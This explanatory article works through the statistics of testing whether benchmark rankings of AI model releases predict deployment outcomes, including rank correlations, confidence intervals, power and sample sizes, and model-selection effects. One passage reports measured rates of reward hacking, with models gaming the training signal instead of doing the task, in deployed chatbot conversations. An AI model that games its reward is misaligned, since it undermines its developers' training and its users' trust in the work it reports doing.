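# How Many Model Releases It Takes to Test Whether Benchmark Rankings Predict Deployment Outcomes

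## What a correlation between benchmark scores and deployment outcomes measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A release is a model version that a developer makes available to users. AI developers publish benchmark scores with new releases, which rank competing releases from best to worst. Releases can also be ranked by a deployment outcome, which is anything measured in real use, such as how often people prefer a model, how much they get done with it, how many problems they run into, or what share of its suggestions they act on. A correlation between benchmark scores and deployment outcomes is a single number that measures how well the two rankings match.

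Buyers, developers and regulators use such a number in much the same way, to judge whether releases will rank the same in deployment as on a benchmark. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) call this property predictive validity, the correlation between rank inside the test sample and rank outside it. Practitioners are already wary of benchmarks. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work, who readily used benchmarks to compare models. Although a low score could stop a deployment, a high score was not enough to secure one, and the interviewees used benchmarks more often to reject a model than to choose one.

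Even a well-made benchmark can rank models differently from their deployment outcomes, because it holds the prompts fixed while users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a benchmark comparison and a live experiment therefore estimate different quantities, and predicting one from the other requires some knowledge of how users change their prompts in response to each model.

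### One row per release

The small table below shows the data for such a correlation across five imaginary releases. The outcome is the share of suggestions that users acted on.

| Release | Benchmark score | Suggestions acted on | Benchmark rank | Outcome rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 41% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 74 | 44% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 35% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 65 | 37% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 58 | 30% | 5 | 5 |

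The sample size is the number of rows, regardless of how much data goes into each one. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users of a code-editor extension, but the votes cover ten models, so a comparison with any benchmark has at most ten rows. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, which makes four rows. More votes or conversations would make each measured outcome more precise without adding a row. Running one release at both high and low reasoning effort doesn't add a row either, since those are two configurations of the same release. Some published comparisons use code-review products, unreleased candidates or competition entries as rows instead of releases. The arithmetic is the same, but the conclusion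 then applies to those products, candidates or entries.

### What goes in the outcome column

User preference is among the easier outcomes to collect. Chi and colleagues showed developers two code completions together, each from a different model, and counted the accepted one as a vote for its model. They then used a statistical model to estimate the strength of each of the ten models from the votes.

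Another kind of outcome is whether people act on a model's suggestions. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 AI tools that review code on GitHub, across about 500,000 reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes). It counted a tool's comment as useful if the developer who wrote the code later addressed it, and used an AI grader to match comments to later changes. This measure misses good advice that developers pass over. In more than half of the reviewed pull requests, no human did anything visible after the review, so the main analysis excludes them.

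Task success with users takes more effort to measure. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes of coding problems, with either no AI help or help from one of seven models, and recorded how many problems each person finished and how fast. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured task time for more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who each worked with one of 13 models. Both studies set the tasks themselves, so they fall somewhere between a benchmark and ordinary use.

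Misbehaviour rates are the outcome that matters most to a safety team or a regulator. Williams and colleagues had an AI grader label real ChatGPT conversations after each release and reported rates per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the rate of one form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead of doing the task) was 35.2. Lower rates are better, so an analyst has to either reverse the ranking or expect a useful capability benchmark to show a negative correlation.

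A benchmark can correlate with one deployment outcome and not with another. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, models with higher benchmark scores made programmers more productive, but the programmers' preferences, such as how often they accepted suggestions, did not correlate with their performance. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Microsoft's tests of candidate models for its coding assistant. One internal benchmark correlated with accepted suggestions at 0.25 in one phase of the work and 0.05 in the next, and with dismissed suggestions at 0.84 and 0.60. Higher-scoring candidates probably showed more suggestions, and so had more of them both accepted and dismissed. Reporting only the correlations with acceptance would have made the benchmark look better. None of these correlations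 was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of pairs tested.

The rows should also differ in little besides the model. A staged rollout comes close to this because the developer gives the new version to a random fraction of users and keeps the rest on the old one for the same period. Gong and colleagues tested their candidates this way. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) treats such randomized experiments as the standard for deciding on a product change, but adds that each one requires traffic and days of waiting, which limits how many a company can run. A launch to everyone at once leaves no comparison group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) points out that advertising, press coverage and the season all change during the same weeks.

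Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an outsider can run old and new versions side by side on the same work, long after launch, without worrying that the developer has quietly changed one of them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 such models from six families, but the outcomes it measured were results on other language tests, not real use. Occasionally an outside event makes a comparison possible. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) counted the pull requests that projects accepted from the same developers before, during and after the interruption.

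### Rho and tau by hand

Spearman's rho starts from the difference between each release's two ranks. In the table above the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring sign. Their squares add up to 4. With n releases and no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

and for the five releases this gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly opposite orders, and values near 0 mean that one order gives little or no guide to the other.

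Kendall's tau compares releases in pairs, and five releases make ten pairs. The benchmark and the outcome rank eight of these pairs in the same order and two, A and B and C and D, in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) use a version that also allows for ties. They prefer tau because researchers use a metric to decide which of two systems is better. At a tau of 0.60, a buyer who picks two of these releases at random and trusts the benchmark will choose the better one 80% of the time.

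The same table gives a rho of 0.80 and a tau of 0.60, so a threshold for "good agreement" on one scale is wrong on the other. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found a gap of about 0.2 between tau and Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, across many pairs of benchmarks. They object to applying one cut-off to both. A single large change in rank also affects rho and tau differently. Suppose E, last on the benchmark, had the best outcome, while A to D kept their benchmark order behind it. Rho would fall to 0, because it squares the rank differences and E's four-place jump would count as 16. Tau would be 0.20, since six of the ten pairs would still agree.

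Both statistics ignore the size of the differences. If the five outcomes had all been between 40% and 41%, in the same order, rho would still be 0.80, but the choice of release would hardly matter. Gevers and Daelemans use rank correlation because the order is what matters when picking a model from a list. A buyer deciding whether a higher-ranked release is worth a higher price also needs to know how much the outcomes differ.

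### Interval, significance test and power

A correlation from a handful of releases is an estimate. Deutsch and colleagues note that, for summarization systems, the value depends on which documents people judged and which systems were compared. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true correlation in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. One common method, the bootstrap, randomly resamples the data thousands of times, allowing repeats, recomputes the correlation each time, and keeps the middle 95% of the results.

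Resampling documents or conversations shows how much the result for these particular systems might vary. Resampling the models, as Gevers and Daelemans do, comes closer to what a buyer wants to know, because the buyer will apply the benchmark to releases outside the original set. The interval can be wide. Zhang and colleagues compared their measure of developer behaviour with a fixed test of 50 pull requests and found a rho of 0.69 across 11 tools, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.94, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from slight to almost perfect.

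A significance test gives the probability (the p-value) that, if no relationship existed, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the one in the data. With five releases, p can be found by counting. If the benchmark carried no information about outcomes, all 120 possible outcome orders would be equally likely. Eight of them give a rho of 0.80 or more, and another eight give −0.80 or less, so p is 16/120, or 0.13. The result is not significant by the usual convention, which requires p to be below 0.05. The same count for tau gives 28/120, or 0.23. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports a real case with five models. Its ranking had a tau of 0.60 with LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 with three benchmarks. The paper describes all four values as "descriptive rather than significant".

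A high p-value is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Patel and colleagues report on a competition in which the public and hidden rankings of 13 teams had a rho of −0.13 (p = 0.71). The interval for rho ran from −0.64 to 0.45, which is consistent with a moderate positive relationship or a stronger negative one. Patel and colleagues call the result "suggestive only".

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a relationship of a given size if it exists. It depends on the number of releases, the strength of the relationship and the threshold for significance. A test on five releases has low power. In the five-release table, perfect agreement gives a p-value of 2/120, about 0.017, but swapping one pair of neighbours raises it to 0.083, so only a perfect match or a perfect reversal can count as significant. A benchmark that predicts deployment well but imperfectly would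 usually fail this test, mostly because there are so few releases.

### Three questions that one correlation cannot settle together

People tend to use a single rho to answer three different questions. One is whether any relationship exists, which is what a significance test is for. For the 11 code-review tools, the correlation is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.019). This is little help to a buyer, who could have guessed that better tools do somewhat better on both measures.

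The strength of the relationship matters more for a decision than whether it is statistically significant, and the interval shows how uncertain that strength is. The same significant result is compatible with a rho of 0.12, at which the fixed test would be almost useless for choosing between two tools, and with a rho of 0.94, at which it could nearly replace measuring developer behaviour.

Testing whether one benchmark predicts deployment better than another is harder still, because the difference between their two correlations needs its own confidence interval. Gevers and Daelemans handle this properly. They correlate an original benchmark and its corrected version with the same later task, then calculate the difference between the two correlations. They repeat this thousands of times, resampling the models each time and using the same sample for both correlations. They found that the corrections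 did not substantially improve prediction.

If one benchmark's correlation with deployment outcomes is significant and another's is not, that doesn't establish that the first benchmark predicts better. The Copilot data illustrate this, although they compare two phases of development rather than two benchmarks. One internal test simulated how users would respond to suggestions. Its ratio of acceptances to rejections correlated with dismissals in live use at −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. The correlation should be negative if the test is useful, because a better ratio should mean fewer dismissals. The unadjusted intervals were roughly −0.95 to −0.09 and −0.92 to 0.34. Only the first excludes zero, but nearly all of it lies within the second, so the results don't show that the test worked in one phase and stopped working in the next.

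### An example with twelve releases

The calculations that follow use an imaginary case in which four developers have each released three models. All twelve models have a score on the same benchmark and a value for the same deployment outcome, and higher is better on both. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 114, so rho is 1 − 684/1,716, or 0.60.

Twelve releases is a realistic sample, and a benchmark's makers might well cite a correlation of 0.60 as evidence that their ranking carries over to real use. Taking that correlation at face value assumes that the releases are unrelated to one another and that both the benchmark scores and the deployment outcomes are measured without error. Later sections drop these assumptions one at a time and recompute what the 0.60 shows.

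## How many independent releases an estimate needs

Suppose for now that the releases are independent and that every benchmark score and deployment outcome is exact. The strength of the true relationship and the number of releases then determine what a correlation can show. With the number of releases usually available, a study can detect a strong relationship but can rarely determine how strong it is.

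### The lowest p-value a study can reach

With n releases, there are n! possible outcome orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Only one order matches the benchmark ranking perfectly and only one reverses it, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/n!. For four releases, that is 2/24, or 0.083, so a study of that size cannot reach significance at 0.05 even if the two rankings are identical. The minimum falls to 0.017 with five releases and 0.003 with six.

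A one-sided test, which counts only positive correlations as evidence, is easier to pass. Four releases in perfect agreement give p = 1/24, or 0.042. Lane, in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, shows that five pairs with one swap of neighbours also pass (p = 0.042). A one-sided test is legitimate only if the analyst chose it before seeing the data and would have treated a strong negative correlation as no finding. Ignoring a negative correlation is hard to defend here, because higher-scoring models sometimes do worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow fast and then collapse.

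With more releases, a weaker correlation between the rankings can be statistically significant. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient*, rho must reach 0.886 with six releases, 0.738 with eight and 0.587 with twelve to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. The imaginary twelve-release study's rho of 0.60 is just above the threshold.

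This kind of test is called a permutation test, and it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) treats the t test as an approximation to it from the days before computers. In its comparison of telephone repair times, the t test gave a p-value of 0.0045 and the permutation test gave 0.0171. For Spearman's rho, Ramsey (1989) tabulated exact critical values for 3 to 18 pairs in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation*, and an R package by Savicky, *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, does the exact calculation for up to 22.

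The test is exact only for the hypothesis that benchmark and outcome are completely unrelated. They can be related even when rho is zero, for example if outcomes vary widely among the highest and lowest scorers but not in the middle. *A robust Spearman correlation coefficient permutation test* reports that the usual tests can then have the wrong false-positive rate, and proposes permuting a rescaled version of rho. For a first look at a dozen releases, this problem matters less than the small sample size.

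### The interval around rho and tau

Because rho cannot exceed 1, estimates near the top of the scale have little room to err upwards and a lot of room to err downwards. The standard way to compute an interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is therefore to stretch the scale first:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

where r is the observed correlation. On the stretched scale the errors are roughly normal. For Spearman's rho, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give their variance as

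(1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)

The 95% interval is z plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, converted back to the original scale.

In the twelve-release example, r is 0.60, so z is 0.693. The variance is 1.18/9, or 0.131, and its square root is 0.362. The limits on the stretched scale are −0.017 and 1.403, which convert back to about −0.02 and 0.89, so the benchmark could predict the deployment outcome very well or not at all.

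This interval includes zero although the permutation test was significant, because the two methods use different variances. The test uses the variance for a true correlation of zero, where the r²/2 term disappears. The interval uses the variance at 0.60, which is 18% larger, and this moves the lower limit from just above zero to just below it. That difference is too small to base a decision on.

For Kendall's tau, the variance on Fisher's z scale is 0.437/(n − 4), where n is the number of releases. A rho of 0.60 typically goes with a tau of about 0.42. With twelve releases, that tau means that 47 of the 66 pairs are in the same order on both measures, and its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.72. A buyer who used the benchmark to choose between two releases would therefore pick the better one somewhere between 50% and 86% of the time.

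The table shows how the threshold for significance and the interval around an observed 0.60 change with the number of releases.

| Releases | Smallest significant rho (two-sided 5%) | 95% interval if the observed rho is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.738 | −0.25 to 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.648 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.587 | −0.02 to 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.521 | 0.08 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.447 | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.362 | 0.28 to 0.80 |
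| 50 | 0.279 | 0.36 to 0.76 |

Going from 8 to 20 releases removes most of the doubt about whether a relationship exists, but much less of the doubt about how strong it is. Rho could still be 0.17 or 0.84, and those values would lead to opposite decisions about whether to rely on the benchmark.

### Releases needed for a given correlation

The same variance shows how many releases a study should have before it starts. For the interval to exclude zero, the observed z must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true z were exactly that far above zero, about half of all studies would fall short by bad luck. To succeed 80% of the time, the true z has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The total is 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

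n = 3 + (1 + rho²/2) × (2.80 / z)²

where rho is now the true correlation and z is its value on Fisher's scale. For a true rho of 0.60, 2.80/0.693 is 4.04, its square is 16.3, and multiplying by 1.18 gives 19.3. Adding 3 and rounding up makes 23 releases.

An older version of the formula, from Fieller, Hartley and Pearson in 1957, uses a constant 1.06 in place of 1 + rho²/2, so it gives a slightly lower release count at high correlations.

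| True rho | Releases needed (Bonett and Wright's variance) | Releases needed (constant 1.06) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 89 | 90 |
| 0.8, to be told apart from 0.5 | 38 | 31 |

The numbers are for 80% power and a two-sided 5% threshold. A useful check is the rule of thumb in *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, a statistics page from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge. For at least 80% power, the required sample is 8 divided by the squared correlation, or 13, 23 and 50 for correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is for Pearson's correlation, but it gives nearly the same numbers.

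Twelve releases are therefore about enough to detect a true rho of 0.8, but far too few to detect a true rho of 0.6. With twelve releases, an observed rho must reach 0.587 to be significant, so if the true value were 0.60, only about half of such studies would get a significant result. If the true value were 0.40, only about a quarter would, and all of those would report a rho of at least 0.587, nearly one and a half times the true value. People are more likely to publish and cite significant results, so a reader who sees a rho of 0.60 from twelve releases has some reason to suspect that the true value is lower.

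The last row of the table, which compares a true rho of 0.8 with one of 0.5, is closer to what a buyer wants to know. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed scores, a benchmark with a rho of 0.8 picks the better of two releases about 80% of the time, and one with a rho of 0.5 about 67% of the time. Telling them apart takes 31 to 38 releases. The distance from 0.5 to 0.8 on Fisher's scale equals the distance from 0 to 0.5, so with a constant variance, distinguishing 0.8 from 0.5 takes as many releases as distinguishing 0.5 from 0. This calculation compares one benchmark with a fixed value of 0.5. Comparing two benchmarks on the same releases requires a different calculation, which also depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other.

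Measuring the strength of the relationship takes even more releases. Bonett and Wright calculated the sample size needed for a 95% confidence interval of a given width. For a rho of 0.60, an interval 0.3 wide requires 86 releases, and one 0.2 wide requires 189. For a tau of 0.40, an interval 0.3 wide requires 57. This lower number overstates tau's advantage, because tau is smaller than rho for the same data, so an interval of the same width is less precise relative to tau's size. Both measures require several times more than the five to twenty comparable releases that most studies can find.

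### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that rho is continuous and has normal errors, but neither assumption holds with few releases. For a true rho of 0.999, the formula requires only four releases, although a correlation across four releases can never be significant.

One reason is that rho can take only certain values, which are 0.1 apart with five releases. With six releases, 24 of the 720 possible orders give a rho of at least 0.886 or at most −0.886, so a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 3.3%. This lower rate reduces the test's power, and the formula doesn't account for that reduction.

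Bonett and Wright also tested their variance formula only on samples of 20 or more pairs. For each combination of true correlation and sample size, they drew 20,000 random samples and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value. At 20 pairs and a true rho of 0.9, their interval contained it 95.1% of the time, against 92.4% for the version with the constant 1.06. This is a good reason to prefer the first column of the table for strong correlations. Entries below 20 in either column extend the formula beyond the range they tested, so the 12 for a true rho of 0.8 is only approximate.

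Small samples also underestimate the true correlation slightly, on average. Zimmerman, Zumbo and Williams found this bias in simulations, and it was somewhat larger for Spearman's rho. With twelve releases and a true rho of 0.60, the average observed value is about 0.56.

For fewer than about 20 releases, a simulation is safer than the formula and takes only a few lines of code. The analyst draws n pairs of values from a population with the assumed correlation, ranks them, computes rho and compares it with the exact critical value for n. The share of significant results over perhaps 10,000 repetitions estimates the power. The analyst can also simulate complications that the formula cannot account for, such as several releases from one developer or a noisy outcome.

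### More questions or more users do not add releases

Researchers can nearly always collect more data on the models they already have, but this doesn't increase the number of releases, which is the sample size for the correlation. With twelve releases, the denominator of the correlation's variance is 12 − 3 = 9, whether each release has a thousand users or a million. The interval from −0.02 to 0.89 was already calculated as if measurement were perfect, so more users per release would not narrow it.

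"Power" can mean the power to tell two models apart or to detect a correlation across models, and the two are easily confused. Adding questions or users helps tell two models apart. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had people check which facts from a reference summary appeared in summaries written by different systems. For two systems of fairly similar quality, the power to detect the difference was about 0.20 with 100 documents and about 0.50 with 500. The study collected annotations for 22,000 summaries in all, but no dataset had more than 12 systems, so a system-level correlation on a single dataset could have at most 12 data points.

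*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined large sets of human preferences and found that most comparisons between models have small margins, which take far more judgments to detect than researchers usually collect. Many inconclusive comparisons therefore reflect too little data to tell even two models apart, and are not evidence that the models are equally good. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) came with any statistical test.

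An estimate can depend heavily on which models were tested, even when each model's score is precise. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of how persuasive a model is on the same 15 models. They used a pilot run to set the number of items in each test, and one test used 1,320 attempts per model. Eight of the nine tests gave stable scores, with random halves of a test's items producing closely matching results (reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.99). These eight tests agreed only weakly with one another, at an average rho of 0.25. Correcting for the remaining noise raised this only to 0.29, so more items would have made little difference. The interval that allows for the choice of models ran from 0.00 to 0.50.

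Dementaviciute and colleagues included 15 models, partly because of published advice to use at least ten. They estimate that the standard error of a single correlation near zero is about 0.27, and claim only that this is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from none. Their study compares tests with other tests, but the standard error is calculated the same way when one of the variables is a deployment outcome.

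Testing each system on more data narrows one kind of interval. In a 2022 paper on summarization metrics, Deutsch and colleagues computed each system's automatic scores on all 11,490 test documents instead of only the 100 that people had judged. The variance of those scores fell by about 99%, and the intervals for their correlation with human judgment became 16% narrower on one dataset and 51% narrower on the other. But these intervals apply only to the 25 and 16 systems in the two datasets. They leave out the larger uncertainty about how the metric would do on other systems.

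### Resampling items, models or both

The bootstrap can represent either kind of uncertainty, depending on what the analyst resamples. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) treat the data as a grid with a row for each system and a column for each document. They resample the columns alone, the rows alone, or both together. Resampling both is for conclusions meant to hold for new systems on new documents.

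The method needs a small change for comparisons with deployment, because the benchmark's questions and the product's users are separate samples, and each release usually has its own users. The analyst draws releases first, then questions for the benchmark column and, within each chosen release, users for the outcome column. A company that only wants to know whether the benchmark ranked its current twelve models correctly can keep the releases fixed.

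To see which method works best, Deutsch, Dror and Roth randomly split the systems and documents of three datasets in half. They computed a 95% interval from one half, checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other half, and did this 1,000 times. For one metric, the table shows how often the interval contained that correlation.

| What the interval allows for | 58 systems | 25 systems | 16 systems |
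|---|---|---|---|
| Other documents only | 58% | 68% | 70% |
| Other systems only | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 85% | 87% |

Resampling only documents did worst on all three datasets, so the paper concludes that more of the variation comes from the systems than from the documents. It recommends resampling both, because those results come closest to 95%.

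That target is probably too high, because the correlation in the second half is also an uncertain estimate from a small number of systems. An interval that contains the true correlation 95% of the time would contain a second estimate of the same precision only about 83% of the time, because both estimates have errors, often in opposite directions. By that standard, resampling both systems and documents was about right for the 58 systems and too cautious for the 16, where each half had eight. Resampling the documents counts some of their noise twice, which helps explain the excess caution. Resampling only documents gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard.

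Estimates based on fewer systems also have wider intervals. For the widely used metric ROUGE-2, Deutsch, Dror and Roth obtained an interval for tau of 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. The second interval is almost four times as wide, even though its dataset had about twice as many documents.

Resampling treats anything the analyst leaves out as fixed. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by a language model, the omitted source of variation was the grader. Resampling only the items gave a margin of error of 0.34 to 0.49 points, but the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect was 0.58 to 1.24 points. The margin was too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

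### Why eight or ten models are too few to resample

Resampling over models measures the right kind of uncertainty, but the result is unreliable with eight or ten models. The bootstrap uses the sample to represent all the models that might have been in it, and eight models represent them poorly. A resample of eight contains about five different models on average, and the rest are repeats. Any given model is missing from 34% of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26%. If one model ranks very differently on the benchmark and in deployment, the interval mostly reflects how often that model was drawn.

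If eight models have the same order on both measures, every resample with at least two different models also has a rho of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. Resampling cannot produce a disagreement that the eight models did not contain, even though a ninth might well have disagreed. Fisher's formula is undefined when rho is exactly 1, so the permutation test is the only one of these methods that still gives a sensible result.

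In less extreme cases the interval tends to be too narrow. For a simple average of eight values, the middle 95% of the bootstrap results is about 22% narrower than the standard small-sample interval, and for ten values it is about 18% narrower. The size of the error is different for a correlation, but it has the same cause, a sample that understates how much the population varies. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* says that this type of interval has poor accuracy in small samples and that, if a statistic is biased, the interval includes the bias twice, once from the original sample and again from the resamples. Since rho is on average too low in small samples, the interval is too low as well.

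Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to 100,000 fixes none of this, because it only gives a more exact answer for the same eight models. For a study of that size, the exact permutation test and a simulation are better guides, and Fisher's interval gives a reasonable rough range.

With a few dozen models, the methods begin to give similar intervals. In one of their forecasting tests, Merrill and colleagues found a rho of −0.42 between 28 models' general capability and the quality of their long-range forecasts. Their bootstrap interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02, and the formula gives −0.69 to −0.04. Most comparisons with deployment have fewer models, and even 28 were barely enough to establish the direction of this moderate relationship.

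## How the choice of models changes the answer

The intervals in the previous section assume that the releases are a random sample from some larger set. In practice, analysts use whichever models have both a benchmark score and an outcome. Even if every score stays the same, selecting different models can make a strong correlation weak or a positive correlation negative.

### Agreement in random and neighbouring subsets

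Most of the evidence comes from benchmark agreement testing, in which researchers judge a benchmark by how well its ranking of models matches the rankings from established benchmarks. These tests cannot show whether a benchmark predicts real use, because they compare it with other benchmarks rather than with deployment outcomes. But two benchmarks often share dozens of models, so researchers can remove some and see how the correlation changes.

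In 2024, Perlitz and colleagues studied how the choice of models affects agreement between benchmarks, using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, with results up to January 2024. They drew random subsets of the models that two benchmarks shared and computed Kendall's tau for each subset. With small subsets, the standard deviation of tau across draws approached 0.25. Tau between Chatbot Arena (the former name of LMArena) and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ranged from about 0.65 (moderate agreement) to 0.99 (near-perfect agreement) depending on how many models they included. A later version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

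Benchmarks agreed less on the order of models that were neighbours in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh, than on random subsets of the same size, and the gap grew as the subsets shrank. Agreement between Chatbot Arena and three other benchmarks was also lower for the top five models than for the top 15. Average tau varied with position in the ranking, from just under 0.5 among the weakest models to below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. The weakest models' scores were also the most spread out, which probably explains part of the difference.

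A high correlation across a whole set of models can therefore hide uncertainty about the order of those in the middle. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. Across twelve models, the benchmark ranking correlated strongly with a ranking based on forecasts of real company changes (rho = 0.92), and the model ranked higher on the benchmark was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. But the models that came fourth to eighth on the real changes scored within 0.2 points of one another, and the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth. A buyer choosing among those five should not expect the benchmark to identify the better model 89% of the time.

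### Is ten models enough?

Perlitz and colleagues recommend sampling at least ten models at random from the whole range available, averaging several reference benchmarks into one, and reporting agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They pass a benchmark if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks, a test that replaces fixed cut-offs for "good" agreement.

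Following all the advice on references, models and cut-offs reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Changing the choice of models had the largest effect by itself, reducing it to 0.20, while each of the other two changes alone reduced it to 0.23. More consistent results can still be wrong or too imprecise to use. The relative cut-off is also lenient. If agreement scores are normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks pass, regardless of how well benchmarks agree in general.

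The advice is also hard to follow in a deployment study. Averaging references would require several deployment outcomes for the same releases, and most studies have only one. Researchers also can't sample a dozen releases at random when only a dozen have outcomes.

A minimum of ten models is better than five, but it doesn't come from a power calculation. By the formula in the previous section, an observed tau of 0.60 from ten models has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.84. If the true rho is 0.60, a study of ten releases has only about a 40% chance of reaching significance. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, sets a higher minimum. It draws no conclusion from the correlation between two benchmarks that share fewer than twenty models, and the only negative correlation it found came from a pair that shared eleven. With twenty models, the interval around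 a tau of 0.60 still runs from 0.35 to 0.77.

Drawing repeated subsets from one pool also makes the results look more stable than they are. Suppose 20 models have scores on two benchmarks, and an analyst repeatedly draws ten of them. Any two draws share five models on average, so their correlations tend to be similar. For a simple average, the standard deviation across draws is about 71% of what it would be with ten new models each time, and the effect on a correlation is similar. The figure falls to 45% with subsets of 16 and to zero with all 20, because every draw is then the same, although a different 20 models could give a different answer. When the shared pool is small, part of the apparent gain from larger subsets comes from this overlap.

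A stricter check uses models released after the data were collected. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this for predictions of benchmark scores. For each of 27 releases, it fitted its prediction method only to earlier models, then added a few of the new model's scores. With five of these scores, the predictions came within 4.83 points of the true values, and with ten, within 2.57. Adding these scores helped more than adding more of the older models. The study did not look at deployment outcomes, but it suggests that data on many past models can only partly replace data on the new one.

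### Why a narrow range lowers the correlation

Agreement usually falls among neighbouring models even if the benchmark is equally informative about all of them. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose that across a wide set of models, the outcome rises linearly with the benchmark score, with some scatter, and the correlation is 0.90. The score then accounts for 0.90², or 0.81, of the variance in outcomes, and the scatter accounts for the other 0.19. If we keep only models from a narrower band, where the standard deviation of the scores is a third as large, the variance due to the score falls to a ninth of 0.81, or 0.09, but the variance due to scatter stays at 0.19. The score now accounts for 0.09/0.28, or 32%, of the variance, so the correlation falls to √0.32, or 0.57.

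In general, if r is the correlation in the wide set and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow set divided by that in the wide set, then

r in the narrow set = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

A value of u above 1 works in the other direction, from a narrow set to a wider one.

| Spread of scores, relative to the original set | Correlation if originally 0.90 | Correlation if originally 0.60 |
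|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| The same | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| One third | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| One quarter | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The formula assumes that deployment outcomes have a straight-line relationship with benchmark scores, that their scatter around the line is equal at every score, and that the narrow set of models was chosen by benchmark score. It is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's rho.

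The expected gain in the outcome per benchmark point is unchanged, and so is the typical prediction error. But the models are closer together, so an error of the same size is more likely to reverse their order. If a study reports the slope of the line and the typical error, a buyer can apply them to a different set of models much more reliably than the correlation.

A study also needs more releases when the range is narrow. Under the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a correlation of 0.90 with 80% power takes 9 releases, and detecting a correlation of 0.57 with the same power takes about 25.

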